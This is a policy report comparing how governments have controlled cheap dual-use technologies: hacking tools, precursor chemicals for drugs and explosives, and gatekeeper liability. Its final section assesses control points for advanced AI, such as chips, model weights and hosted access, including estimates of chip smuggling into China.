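WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for using its service to attack about 1,400 devices. A judge found NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury awarded WhatsApp more than $167 million in May 2025. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation for actual losses, but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. The order may matter more than the money, since NSO's customers might want to watch some of WhatsApp's more than two billion users. NSO appealed.

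Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on international standards for commercial hacking tools. Under its voluntary code of practice, published in April 2025, governments should control exports, supervise their own agencies' use of the tools and avoid irresponsible sellers. More than 20 states endorsed the code, but Israel did not. Spyware companies depend on government customers, so they could lose much of their market if many governments followed the code. However, the governments least likely to follow it are also the most likely to misuse spyware.

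### Removing pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike lets penetration testers imitate an intruder who already controls part of a network. Fortra, the American company that owns it, checks customers before selling them a licence. Criminals got around this with stolen or altered copies. Microsoft connected such copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

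In March 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among healthcare organisations, won an American court order against the infrastructure behind these copies. They relied partly on copyright law, so they did not have to prove what each user intended. In one week of June 2024, a police operation against the copies, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593.

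Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80 percent in two years. This is the clearest measured result in this area, but it comes from the company that sells the product. Some criminals may have hidden their servers better, and others have moved to similar tools such as Sliver, which is free and open source. The figure also does not measure how many attacks the campaign prevented. Still, the drop shows that a company and the police can make pirated copies of one product harder to use without restricting legitimate testers.

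Sliver's developers let anyone copy it, so there is no licence to enforce. Enforcing licences would therefore fail against the tools that criminals can most easily switch to.

### Canada and the Flipper Zero

The Flipper Zero is a pocket-sized device, priced at about $170, that hobbyists and security testers use to read and copy signals from access cards, remote controls and other wireless equipment. In February 2024, after a sharp rise in car thefts, the Canadian government said it would pursue "all avenues" to ban devices that thieves use to copy car keys' signals, and named the Flipper Zero.

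The Flipper Zero's manufacturer said the device couldn't steal a modern car. Most car keys send a new code each time, so a recorded signal won't work again. Thieves usually relay the signal from a key inside the house to the car outside, which takes different equipment. Canadian officials cited little evidence that thieves were using the Flipper Zero.

By March the Canadian government was talking about restricting such devices to "legitimate actors", and it seems to have dropped the idea of a general ban. In June 2024 Parliament made it a crime to possess or distribute an electronic device for stealing a vehicle, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The offence depends on criminal purpose rather than on the product itself, which is close to how the Budapest Convention treats hacking tools.

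### Banning tools or punishing break-ins

The best argument for tool offences is that they let police act before an attack and against people who never attack anyone themselves. Esteves could have claimed that his customers broke into computers and he did not. Many intruders are also in countries that won't extradite them, but police may be able to arrest the seller. Germany's government cited the easy spread of hacking tools as a reason for punishing their distribution, so it responded to wider access by adding a rule on makers and suppliers to its existing rules on use.

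Tool offences are much less effective against skilled criminals, who can write their own software or get it from someone abroad. The burden falls on defenders, because they are easier to identify and have more to lose from an investigation. Chris Anley of NCC Group, a British security company, told MPs that the law can put defenders at legal risk for routine investigative steps (CyberUp Campaign's *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026)). If that risk stops researchers from looking for flaws, criminals will find more flaws first.

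The drafters of the Budapest Convention compared their tool offence to an older treaty against counterfeiting money. The comparison is as weak for most hacking tools as it is for gun parts, because every large company needs someone to test its network with them. It works better for a service like Esteves's, which had hardly any honest customers. An offence limited to such products, or to sellers who knowingly supply criminals, would cover most of the people prosecutors have convicted. A broader ban would mainly add defenders and hobbyists, whom prosecutors have generally chosen to leave alone.

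## How well do controls on ingredients work?

Unlike hacking tools, most illegal drugs and home-made bombs require raw materials, and their makers often depend on chemicals from legitimate companies. Governments have therefore regulated precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into drugs or explosives. Illegal drug makers won't apply for a licence, but the companies that supply their chemicals have a reason to comply because they could lose their business.

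The best evidence concerns methamphetamine. When American officials cut off two large suppliers of its ingredients in 1995, use fell sharply, then recovered within about 18 months. Later limits on pharmacy sales closed many small laboratories but don't seem to have changed how many people took the drug. Researchers know much less about controls on explosives ingredients, because bomb attacks are rare and nobody can count the people who gave up on building a bomb.

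### The 1995 shutdown

Methamphetamine producers in the 1990s relied on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, two decongestants. Making either one requires a complex industrial process, so there are few producers, as Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective* (2013). That made the two chemicals a likely chokepoint for methamphetamine production.

A new federal law allowed the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to revoke a chemical distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the agency shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared prices, health records and arrests before and after the shutdown, using mostly Californian data.

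| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 percent | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Down 50 percent | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Down 35 percent | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50 percent | Near the earlier level within 18 months |

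Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not fall at the same time, so a general change in drug use is unlikely to explain the before-and-after difference. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

Researchers quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* called the shutdown possibly the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major drug. They also warned that the success depended on a highly concentrated market and might be difficult to repeat with cocaine or heroin.

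### From bulk powder to cold tablets

Congress began restricting these chemicals in 1988, when it regulated bulk powder but not tablets. A 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets. A 1996 law tightened the rules on other products but exempted blister packs, and a 2000 law lowered the sales thresholds but kept that exemption. Dobkin and colleagues write that producers responded to each law by switching to whatever was still unregulated. Many ended up using cold medicine from ordinary shops.

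Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, which can be used to make methamphetamine. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required identification, and 24 required shops to keep a logbook of buyers. A federal law then imposed similar rules nationwide, including a limit of 9 grams a month, according to *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, a study of the inconvenience such rules cause shoppers.

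Because the states acted in different months, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had restrictions with states that did not yet have them. This is a stronger design than the 1995 study's. They estimated that the laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36 percent and domestic production capacity by about a quarter. The biggest drop, 54 percent, was among laboratories that could make between two and eight ounces at a time. The estimated drop among the largest laboratories was 22 percent, which could have been due to chance.

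Drug use did not measurably change. The share of workers who failed a drug test stayed the same, and the estimate ruled out a change of more than about a tenth. Hospital tests, arrests and prices showed no clear effect either.

The likely reason is that small laboratories made a minority of the methamphetamine that Americans used. The DEA estimated the share from laboratories with a capacity under ten pounds at 35 percent in 2004. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine seized at the Mexican border rose 19 percent, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose 35 percent. These increases partly reflect police effort, but they are consistent with imports replacing local production.

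The pharmacy limits were still useful. Methamphetamine laboratories can catch fire and leave toxic waste behind, so having fewer of them is a benefit even if nobody stops taking the drug.

Stricter rules had similar results. Mississippi began requiring a prescription for these medicines in 2010. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories, but they found no effect on methamphetamine prices and thought production might move out of state. In the Czech Republic, sales limits did not shrink the market, and organised crime took a larger part in it, according to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*.

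### Wholesalers, pharmacies and company closures

*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. Rules on wholesalers worked in 5 of 10 cases, and rules on retail sales in 7 of 25. Both company closures it examined worked, including one in 1995.

These fractions suggest that it is better to act where a few companies handle large quantities. They are not reliable success rates, because an intervention could count as effective even if its benefits lasted only months. Twenty of the 26 studies were American, and seven had a high risk that some unrelated event had influenced the results. James K. Cunningham led many of the studies, and *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) examined twelve from his team.

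Controls were ineffective when they covered chemicals that drug makers were not using, when they affected only small operations, or when suppliers found new sources or routes.

A few effects seem to have lasted much longer than 18 months. In December 2006 the DEA restricted a chemical used in making cocaine, and in March 2007 Mexico closed a company accused of illegally importing more than 60 tons of pseudoephedrine. R&D World (2016) describes a University of Arizona study that linked these two actions to large reductions, lasting about eight years, in the number of American cocaine and methamphetamine users.

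The cocaine result is plausible because the chemical was a direct substitute for one the government had controlled since 1989, so the new rule removed the most convenient way to evade the old one. But the rule may account for only part of the result, because coca growing in Colombia also declined in those years and Mexican cartels were fighting one another. The methamphetamine result is harder to accept because the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past year rose by 195 percent between 2010 and 2018, according to *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, a medical review.

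### Why the effects fade

An ingredient control works as long as the substitutes are worse, slower to get or easier for the police to notice. Giommoni writes that after a disruption, drug producers may quit, switch to other ingredients or methods, or smuggle the old ones. After the 1995 disruption, they took more than a year to recover fully. People who made methamphetamine from a box of cold tablets could find a substitute faster, because imported methamphetamine was already on sale.

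Mexico went through the same sequence on a larger scale. It began controlling pseudoephedrine imports in 2005 and banned them in 2008. Researchers estimated that the 2005 controls reduced voluntary treatment admissions for methamphetamine in Mexico by 12 percent (Medical Xpress, *Drug control efforts in Mexico reduce methamphetamine treatment admissions in Mexico*, 2010). Seizure data from UNODC, the United Nations drugs office, show that traffickers worldwide relied increasingly on a different family of chemicals between 2014 and 2021. After governments put some of those chemicals under international control, traffickers in some countries went back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two-thirds of the methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024.

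International controls list chemicals by name, so a producer can order a closely related chemical that isn't on the list yet. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the drug treaties, calls this system reactive. INCB (2023) recommends that governments also monitor drug-making equipment and get companies to report suspicious transactions, since a clerk can notice a strange order even for an unlisted chemical.

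Would-be bombers are probably worse at finding substitutes than drug traffickers. A trafficker has steady profits, experienced chemists and years to solve the problem. Someone planning a bombing may be working alone with little money, and may give up or make a mistake if he can't get the usual ingredients. But a drug control that stops half the supply is a success, while a single bomber who gets past the rules can kill many people.

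### How Europe regulates bomb ingredients

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) has applied since February 2021, when it replaced weaker rules from 2013. It combines limits on concentration, licences and reports:

- Anyone may buy a listed chemical below a set concentration. Hydrogen peroxide, a common bleach and disinfectant, is on open sale up to 12 percent.
- Members of the public may not buy, possess or use stronger versions unless their country offers licences and grants them one. For hydrogen peroxide, licences can go up to 35 percent. For some chemicals, countries can't offer licences at all.
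- Businesses and farmers don't need a licence, but the seller must check who they are, what their trade is and what they want the chemical for.
- Shops and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours, even if they refuse the sale. This duty extends to a second list of chemicals that anyone may buy.

Before issuing a licence, officials must consider whether a weaker product would do the job, along with the applicant's criminal record and storage arrangements.

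European officials think these controls help. According to a European Union summary (2019), fewer precursors were available to the public after the 2013 rules. The Council of the European Union said those rules had "contributed to reducing the threat", though it still wanted stronger ones. The reduced availability is evidence that shops obeyed, but only indirect evidence about attacks, which are too few to analyse the way economists have analysed thousands of drug tests. Some attackers have also switched to knives and vehicles, so even a fall in bombings would not show how many lives the rules had saved. The Regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by February 2026.

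### Chemical security in the United States

American federal law requires dealers in finished explosives to have a licence, but it has no general limits like Europe's on the ingredients the public can buy. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols used fertiliser from a Kansas farm cooperative to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. Congress ordered a registration system for that type of fertiliser in 2007. The Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 but never completed them.

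The main federal programme instead protected places that stored dangerous chemicals. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), facilities had to report certain chemicals if they held more than a threshold amount. Sites that officials considered high-risk also needed an approved plan that met 18 standards, covering measures such as fences, staff checks and incident reports. This made chemicals harder to steal from a plant, but did little to stop someone from buying them in a shop.

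The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). About 3,300 high-risk facilities no longer had to follow the rules (Chemical Facility Security News, *CFATS Expiration Notice*, 2023). They also could no longer check workers against the government's terrorist watchlist. Congress doesn't seem to have revived the programme since.

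Senator Rand Paul argued that CFATS burdened businesses, kept new firms out of the industry and duplicated other agencies' work. He was partly right about the duplication. Government auditors had found that six of the eight other programmes they compared with CFATS had some overlapping requirements, but also that exemptions left possible gaps. Jen Easterly, who ran the agency in charge, told Bloomberg Law in *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) that each day without the programme created "greater and greater risk". Neither Paul nor Easterly could point to a good measurement of the programme's effect. The lapse is hard to use as a natural experiment because it also ended the compulsory incident reports that researchers would need.

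### Stopping a sale and alerting the police

As with DNA orders, a refused buyer can try another seller, so it helps if the first seller also tells the police. The alert can stay useful for longer than the refusal, because the police can act on it even after the buyer has found a substitute.

In February 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about an odd order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. The freight company due to receive the package also contacted the police. Agents discovered that he had already bought other ingredients and was researching targets, which the supplier would not have revealed by only refusing the order. A court later sentenced him to life in prison.

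Alerts about suspicious purchases help only if someone follows them up. Before Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, customs officers had passed his name to the security service because of a small chemical purchase from Poland. The service did not investigate him in time. He had also registered a farm business, which gave him a plausible reason to order tonnes of fertiliser. A seller who checked what business he was in, as the EU now requires, might well have approved the sale.

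Pharmacy logbooks also alerted police to some suspicious buyers. Dobkin and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that police visited people whose names appeared repeatedly. If so, police were finding a larger share of the remaining laboratories, and the number of laboratories fell by more than 36 percent. But logbooks also record everyone who buys the medicine for a cold, and a group can stay under the limit by buying separately and pooling their purchases. The European system collects fewer names because sellers report only suspicious purchases, but it depends on shop staff knowing what to look for.

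### What the rules cost patients, farmers and shops

*Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* (2024) concludes that the early American controls probably did more good than harm, but that the balance worsened as drug producers adapted while the restrictions on people with colds stayed. *Pseudoregulation*, by the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank critical of that country's restrictions, makes a similar complaint. New Zealand required a prescription for pseudoephedrine from 2011, yet the price of methamphetamine has fallen by more than 40 percent since 2009. In 2024 the government let pharmacists sell the medicine without a prescription again.

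European farmers avoid most of the burden because they count as professional users, and hobbyists can apply for a licence in countries that offer one. Shops have to train staff, check customers and keep records. The concentration limits reduce the burden, since a household that needs a disinfectant can buy the weak version without paperwork.

Manufacturers can also change the product, but this only works if the new version is harder to misuse and still does its job. In the 1970s Northern Ireland restricted the strongest ammonium nitrate fertiliser, and farmers used a diluted kind. It still worked on crops, but the IRA learned to make bombs with it. American drug companies kept cold remedies on open shelves by replacing pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, which can't be used to make methamphetamine. In 2023 a panel advising the Food and Drug Administration decided unanimously that phenylephrine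 tablets don't relieve a blocked nose.

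## Did control move away from producers, and when did it hold?

Encryption is the only one of these technologies whose makers were freed from most of their legal duties after it became cheap. In the other cases, governments either kept their existing controls on producers or introduced the first ones after the technology had spread. They also added rules on owners, ingredients and uses, but these seldom replaced the controls on producers. These cases therefore fit poorly with the claim that regulation moves from producers to materials, uses or chokepoints.

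Controls worked best when a few companies supplied something that misusers couldn't quickly replace. Even then, the clearest measured effect, on methamphetamine in 1995, had mostly faded within about 18 months.

### The cases side by side

| Technology | First control point | Control points in late 2026 | What forced the change | Best evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Maker: export licences | Maker: light export rules. Design: access orders to service providers in some countries | Lost sales, online commerce, a court ruling, the failure of escrow | Many foreign browsers stayed at 40 bits. Nobody has counted the crimes or attacks prevented |
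| Gun kits | Maker and seller of finished frames | The same, plus kit sellers | Cheap kits and more unmarked guns | Growth in recovered ghost guns slowed from 34 to about 7 percent a year. No study isolates the rule |
| Gun files and printers | Design: export rules on files | Design: files, and possibly printers from 2029 | Cheap printers and files that stayed online | None for printer blocking, which has not begun |
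| Drones | Use: case-by-case approval of commercial flights | Owner: registration. Design: Remote ID. Maker: approval of new models | Mass sales, and fear of spying through foreign models | 50 percent of commercial and 31 percent of recreational registrations listed Remote ID in April 2025. No measure of misuse |
| Synthetic DNA | No general rule; some suppliers checked voluntarily | Maker and machine, through funding conditions | Cheaper DNA, benchtop machines, weak voluntary checks | Before the new policy, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised influenza fragments in a test |
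| Hacking tools | Use: unauthorised access | Use, plus suppliers who intend or expect a crime | Fear of a market in attack tools | Unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike fell 80 percent in two years, according to its owner |
| Drug ingredients | Ingredient: bulk powder | Ingredient: suppliers, pharmacies and their customers | Drug makers switched to unregulated products | Hospital admissions halved in 1995, then largely recovered within 18 months |
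| Bomb ingredients (EU) | Ingredient: limits on public sales | The same, with stricter checks and reporting | Officials wanted stronger rules | Less was available to the public. Attacks are too rare to compare |

The last column is the weakest because only the row on drug ingredients measures the harm itself before and after a control. The others mostly count guns, copies, registrations or shipments, which can change while the harm stays the same. None includes a figure for leakage, because nobody knows how many people wanted to misuse the technology.

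### Testing the claim

The table shows no government repealing controls on producers because the technology had become cheap and then relying on another kind of rule.

Encryption comes closest to a case where control moved away from producers. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, says the 1990s dispute over encryption ended in liberalisation, which is true of most export licences. But the United States did not replace those licences with a rule on materials or uses, and lost sales probably influenced it more than the spread of free programs did.

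The US Congress first regulated bulk suppliers of drug ingredients, then extended the rules to pharmacy customers buying cold medicine. It kept the controls on bulk suppliers when it added the new ones.

With drones, DNA and hacking tools, control moved toward producers. Governments first regulated users, or had no general rule, and later put duties on makers or suppliers. The printer laws in New York and California give some support to the claim that control moved away from producers, but both states kept their rules for gun makers.

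The table's eight cases are also not fully independent, since two concern guns, two concern chemicals and most involve the American government. They are enough to show that control doesn't always move away from producers, but not to show how often it does.

### Who counts as a producer

More of the table fits a different interpretation, in which governments kept regulating producers and broadened who counts as one. Companies that sold unfinished gun frames began to count as gun sellers in 2022. Drone makers had to build in Remote ID, and makers of benchtop synthesizers now have to build in screening to sell to federally funded customers.

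Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, predicted that once there was no central service left to sue, injured parties would turn to software developers. He was writing after the Supreme Court had ruled against Grokster, a company whose program people used to copy music. The company closed, but the program kept working and its users kept trading files. Zittrain thought the injured parties might ask developers to write programs that someone could recall or modify after a user misused them. That would be a design mandate, and Britain's notice to Apple places a similar duty on a service provider.

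Regulators can also make companies supervise other people. *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that must write inspection rights into their contracts with third parties and then pressure or punish those who break the rules. The American DNA policy gives universities a similar reason to supervise their researchers, because a university can lose funding over one researcher's purchase. *The New Gatekeepers* considers this approach promising for regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed version would give companies a great deal of unaccountable power. New York's printer law runs that risk because it gives customers no way to appeal when a printer blocks a harmless job.

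Thierer and Marcus instead suggest that printer makers and websites hosting designs may need legal immunity, modelled on the American law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. They worry that companies facing lawsuits over customers' misuse would stop offering useful products. That is a good reason to avoid open-ended liability for printers, which have many harmless uses, but a weaker reason to avoid it for a kit that can only be used to make a pistol.

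The rival reading can become as vague as the original claim if "producer" includes every company involved. A fair version would count only companies that make, sell or operate what a misuser needs. That version fits gun kits, drones and DNA well, but it fits printers only loosely, and encryption only in the countries that now put duties on service providers. It doesn't fit the European ban on keeping strong chemicals at home, drone registration or the offence of obtaining a hacking tool, because these rules bind individuals.

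### Kraakman's gatekeepers

Governments turn to companies partly because companies are easier to find than their worst customers. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, set out when that is justified. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who could refuse to help a client commit fraud. Zittrain lists Kraakman's four criteria:

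- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter it.
- Private parties have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else he could go.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties. DNA suppliers easily meet the first two criteria, since punishment can't undo an epidemic and a supplier that skips screening saves money. Most controls on cheap technology fail the reliability criterion. Thierer and Marcus recount that in 2012 the crowdfunding site Indiegogo and the printer maker Stratasys refused to take part in Defense Distributed's plan for a printed gun. The group released its pistol files the next year anyway.

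Kraakman distinguished three kinds of gatekeeper. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, as a pharmacist does when a customer has reached the monthly limit. A chaperone watches for subtler problems over a continuing relationship with the client, as a synthesizer maker could if its customers had to keep buying its reagents. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, as the North Carolina chemical supplier did in 2011. The whistleblower may be the most valuable of the three for cheap technologies, because a refused buyer can usually go elsewhere.

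A later criticism of the theory is that its conditions are too hard to prove. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that supporters must show that adding gatekeeper liability deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, including punishing the responsible people and firms directly. The article is about corporate wrongdoing, but the same problem applies here. For example, nobody has shown that putting blocking software in every printer would prevent more shootings per dollar than hiring more detectives. The criticism is weaker when one undeterred person could kill thousands.

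### Five conditions for a control to hold

Kraakman's criteria concern whether to impose a duty on a company. Once a technology is cheap, whether the resulting control holds seems to depend on five conditions: few suppliers, poor substitutes, a safeguard the owner can't easily remove, little burden on legitimate users, and a tolerable level of leakage.

The clearest evidence that having few suppliers helps regulators comes from Giommoni and colleagues' review of drug studies, where rules on wholesalers worked more often than rules on retail sales. But a control that depends on one company can end suddenly. DJI made nearly all consumer drones, so when it removed its no-fly zones, most American pilots lost that restraint.

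How long a control lasts seems to depend on the available substitutes. Methamphetamine producers needed more than a year to recover from the 1995 shutdown, but imports seem to have quickly offset the later limits on pharmacy sales. Fortra can pursue stolen copies of Cobalt Strike, but an intruder can switch to Sliver, which is free.

A safeguard inside a product holds only if the owner can't easily remove it or get around it. Matt Blaze got around the one in the Clipper chip. Zittrain noticed that owners have less control over software that stays in contact with its author, because the author can add restrictions after the sale. A benchtop synthesizer that needs outside approval before each job uses the same principle. Zittrain opposed ordering software companies to use such a connection to disable other people's programs. He thought a brief panic could produce lasting restrictions, and that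 customers might start avoiding products with automatic updates, which they need for security.

The burden a control places on legitimate users affects whether it survives politically more than whether it stops misuse. The 40-bit limit still kept a lot of foreign traffic readable when American exporters got it lifted. The 2015 draft on intrusion software was dropped before anyone could find out whether it worked. Zittrain adds that the burden falls unevenly. Large software companies can negotiate or defend themselves in court, and anonymous programmers can ignore the law, but small developers who want to obey it give up, as the German author of KisMAC did.

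Conditions that fit cases with known outcomes are easy to find, so this agreement is only modest evidence. The next few years will provide a better test. If the conditions are right, the American rule on benchtop synthesizers should hold better among the buyers it covers than New York's rule on printers, because few companies make synthesizers and hardly anyone could build a substitute. If printed guns become rare in New York while researchers easily get around the synthesizer rule, the conditions are wrong.

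### How much leakage is tolerable

Suppose 1,000 people would attack someone with a certain technology if they could get it, and a control stops 90 percent of them. If each would have done about the same amount of ordinary harm, such as one robbery, that harm also falls by 90 percent, which would be an excellent result for ghost guns.

Suppose that each of the 100 people who get through has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is still about 63 percent. Stopping 990 of the 1,000 people would reduce it to just under 10 percent. To get it down to 1 percent, the control would have to stop 999.

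Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the general form of this calculation:

C = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Here E is the number of people able to cause the catastrophe, P is each person's chance of causing it in a given year, and C is the chance of y years passing without one. If the 1 percent in the example is a yearly risk, the one remaining attacker still has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within about 69 years.

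Sotos estimated how many people could use a future biological weapon by counting authors with at least five publications on genetic techniques over eight years, and found about 180,000. With that many people, the world would have an even chance of getting through a century only if each person's yearly chance of using the weapon were about one in 26 million. The count measures training rather than intent, and the weapon depends on a technique that doesn't exist yet, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows how small the individual risk has to be when so many people have the ability.

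The calculation assumes that each attacker's success or failure is unrelated to the others', which may be wrong. If all 100 used the same recipe, and it had a 1 percent chance of working for everyone and otherwise worked for no one, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 percent. If attackers learned from each other's failures, the risk would be higher.

The example also gives everyone the same chance of success, which probably overstates how well the control works. A control mostly stops people with little skill or patience, so those who get through will be more dangerous than average. If each of the remaining 100 people had a 3 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 95 percent.

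The control in the example still helps a lot, because it reduces the expected number of catastrophes from ten to one. If the world could recover from each one, harm would fall in proportion, as it does for robberies. The 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe matters most when even one would be intolerable. Thierer and Marcus accept restrictions in advance if they pass a cost-benefit test and address roughly this kind of harm, which they describe as immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

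None of the controls in the table has been shown to stop 99.9 percent of would-be misusers, or even 90 percent. The 97 percent figure is the rate at which screening software detected AI-redesigned proteins, not the share of attackers it would stop.

### How much each control has to watch

The controls also differ in what they record about people, who holds the records and whom anyone examines.

| Control | What it records | Who holds the records | Who or what gets examined |
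|---|---|---|---|
| US gun sales | Buyers' forms and serial numbers | Dealers, then ATF when a shop closes | Every buyer at a licensed dealer. Police use the records only for a trace |
| Printer blocking (New York) | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Every print job |
| Remote ID | Identifier and position during flight | No central store of flights. The FAA holds owners' names | Flights near someone with a receiver |
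| US DNA policy | Orders and customer checks, for at least eight years | Suppliers. Federal authorities receive flagged orders | Every order of 50 letters or more. Specialists review matches |
| US pharmacy limits | Buyers' names and purchases | Shops | Every buyer of the medicine |
| EU bomb ingredients | Business buyers' details and suspicious transactions | Sellers and the authorities | Business buyers, licence applicants and anyone a seller reports |
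| UK notice to Apple | Cloud data that Apple can unlock | Apple | Accounts that officials have legal authority to search |
| EU message scanning (2022 proposal) | Suspected abuse material | Service providers | Every message under a scanning order |
| Hacking-tool offences | Nothing routinely | Nobody | Suspects |

To close two chemical suppliers in 1995, officials only had to examine those two businesses, so they needed no records about the public. This is a large advantage of controlling a chokepoint, because controls closer to the final user require officials to check more innocent people.

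Checking everyone's activity and keeping records of it are separate burdens. A laboratory can have every DNA sequence checked while revealing little of it. Remote ID, the system drones use to broadcast their identity and location, involves no routine check of every flight, but it lets anyone with enough receivers build an archive of flights.

Secrecy makes some access orders hard for outsiders to assess. In the Apple case, the tribunal has issued sealed rulings and has yet to decide which details of the notice can become public, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. Researchers can't weigh the benefits of such orders against their drawbacks without knowing how many exist or what they require.

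Letting fewer attackers through usually means watching more people. Tip-offs from alert sellers may catch a careless bomber, but nobody could expect them to stop 999 attackers out of 1,000. Stopping that many would mean covering nearly every seller, machine and order. This may be practical for synthetic DNA, because the buyers are mostly laboratories that already keep records and follow biosafety rules. For private messages, it would mean inspecting billions of ordinary conversations a day.

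## Which control points does AI have, and which are in use?

A developer trains an advanced AI model on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that it owns or rents. Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The developer can keep that file on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model (hosted access), or publish it as open weights. People then use the model for good or bad purposes. A government could regulate any of these stages.

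In late 2026 the United States restricts exports of the best chips and has just begun to restrict renting them out, but it has no export control on model weights. The European Union and some American states place legal obligations on the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, voluntarily vet customers who want to use their models' strongest cyber capabilities. Most of these controls depend on the weights staying private.

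The table applies the five conditions under which controls on cheap technologies tended to hold.

| Control point | Few suppliers | Poor substitutes | Safeguard hard to remove | Light burden on legitimate users | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Partly: Chinese chips are weaker | No: buyers can resell them | Mostly | Large, by one estimate |
| Data centres | Partly | Partly: customers can rent elsewhere | Yes: the operator can end access | No: many ownership checks | Unknown |
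| Developers | Yes, for the strongest models | Partly: some are beyond the law's reach | Only if the weights stay private | Yes | Unknown |
| Private weights | Yes | Partly: open models are months behind | Yes, unless someone steals the file | Yes | Unknown |
| Published weights | No | No | No | Yes | Nothing left to control |
| Hosted access | Yes | Partly: open models are months behind | Partly: users can disguise requests | Partly: defenders must prove who they are | Unknown |
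| Harmful uses | No | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes | Unknown |

### Chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips companies use to train AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones. The US Commerce Department first restricted exports of these chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly since. Nvidia can't sell China its current chips, but it can apply for licences to sell the older H200. The Federal Register (2026) sets out the conditions, which include capping shipments to China at half the number sold in the United States. Buyers must also screen out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment.

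*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch combined two estimates of chip smuggling into China. The first started with chips that prosecutors or journalists say were smuggled, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each might sell. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both estimates use a few of the same cases. The first also relies on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling.

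Two unproven cases make up nearly 90 percent of the alleged total behind the first estimate. In one, prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion of servers, and at least $510 million worth went to China. The FBI says the men set up fake equipment to pass audits. One of them, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose data centres appear to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

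Trade records support the general picture. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

If Epoch's central estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's, which means China had roughly a tenth of the world's total even with the smuggling. These shares don't measure the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how much China would have bought without them. Still, the controls have probably made large-scale training in China slower and more expensive.

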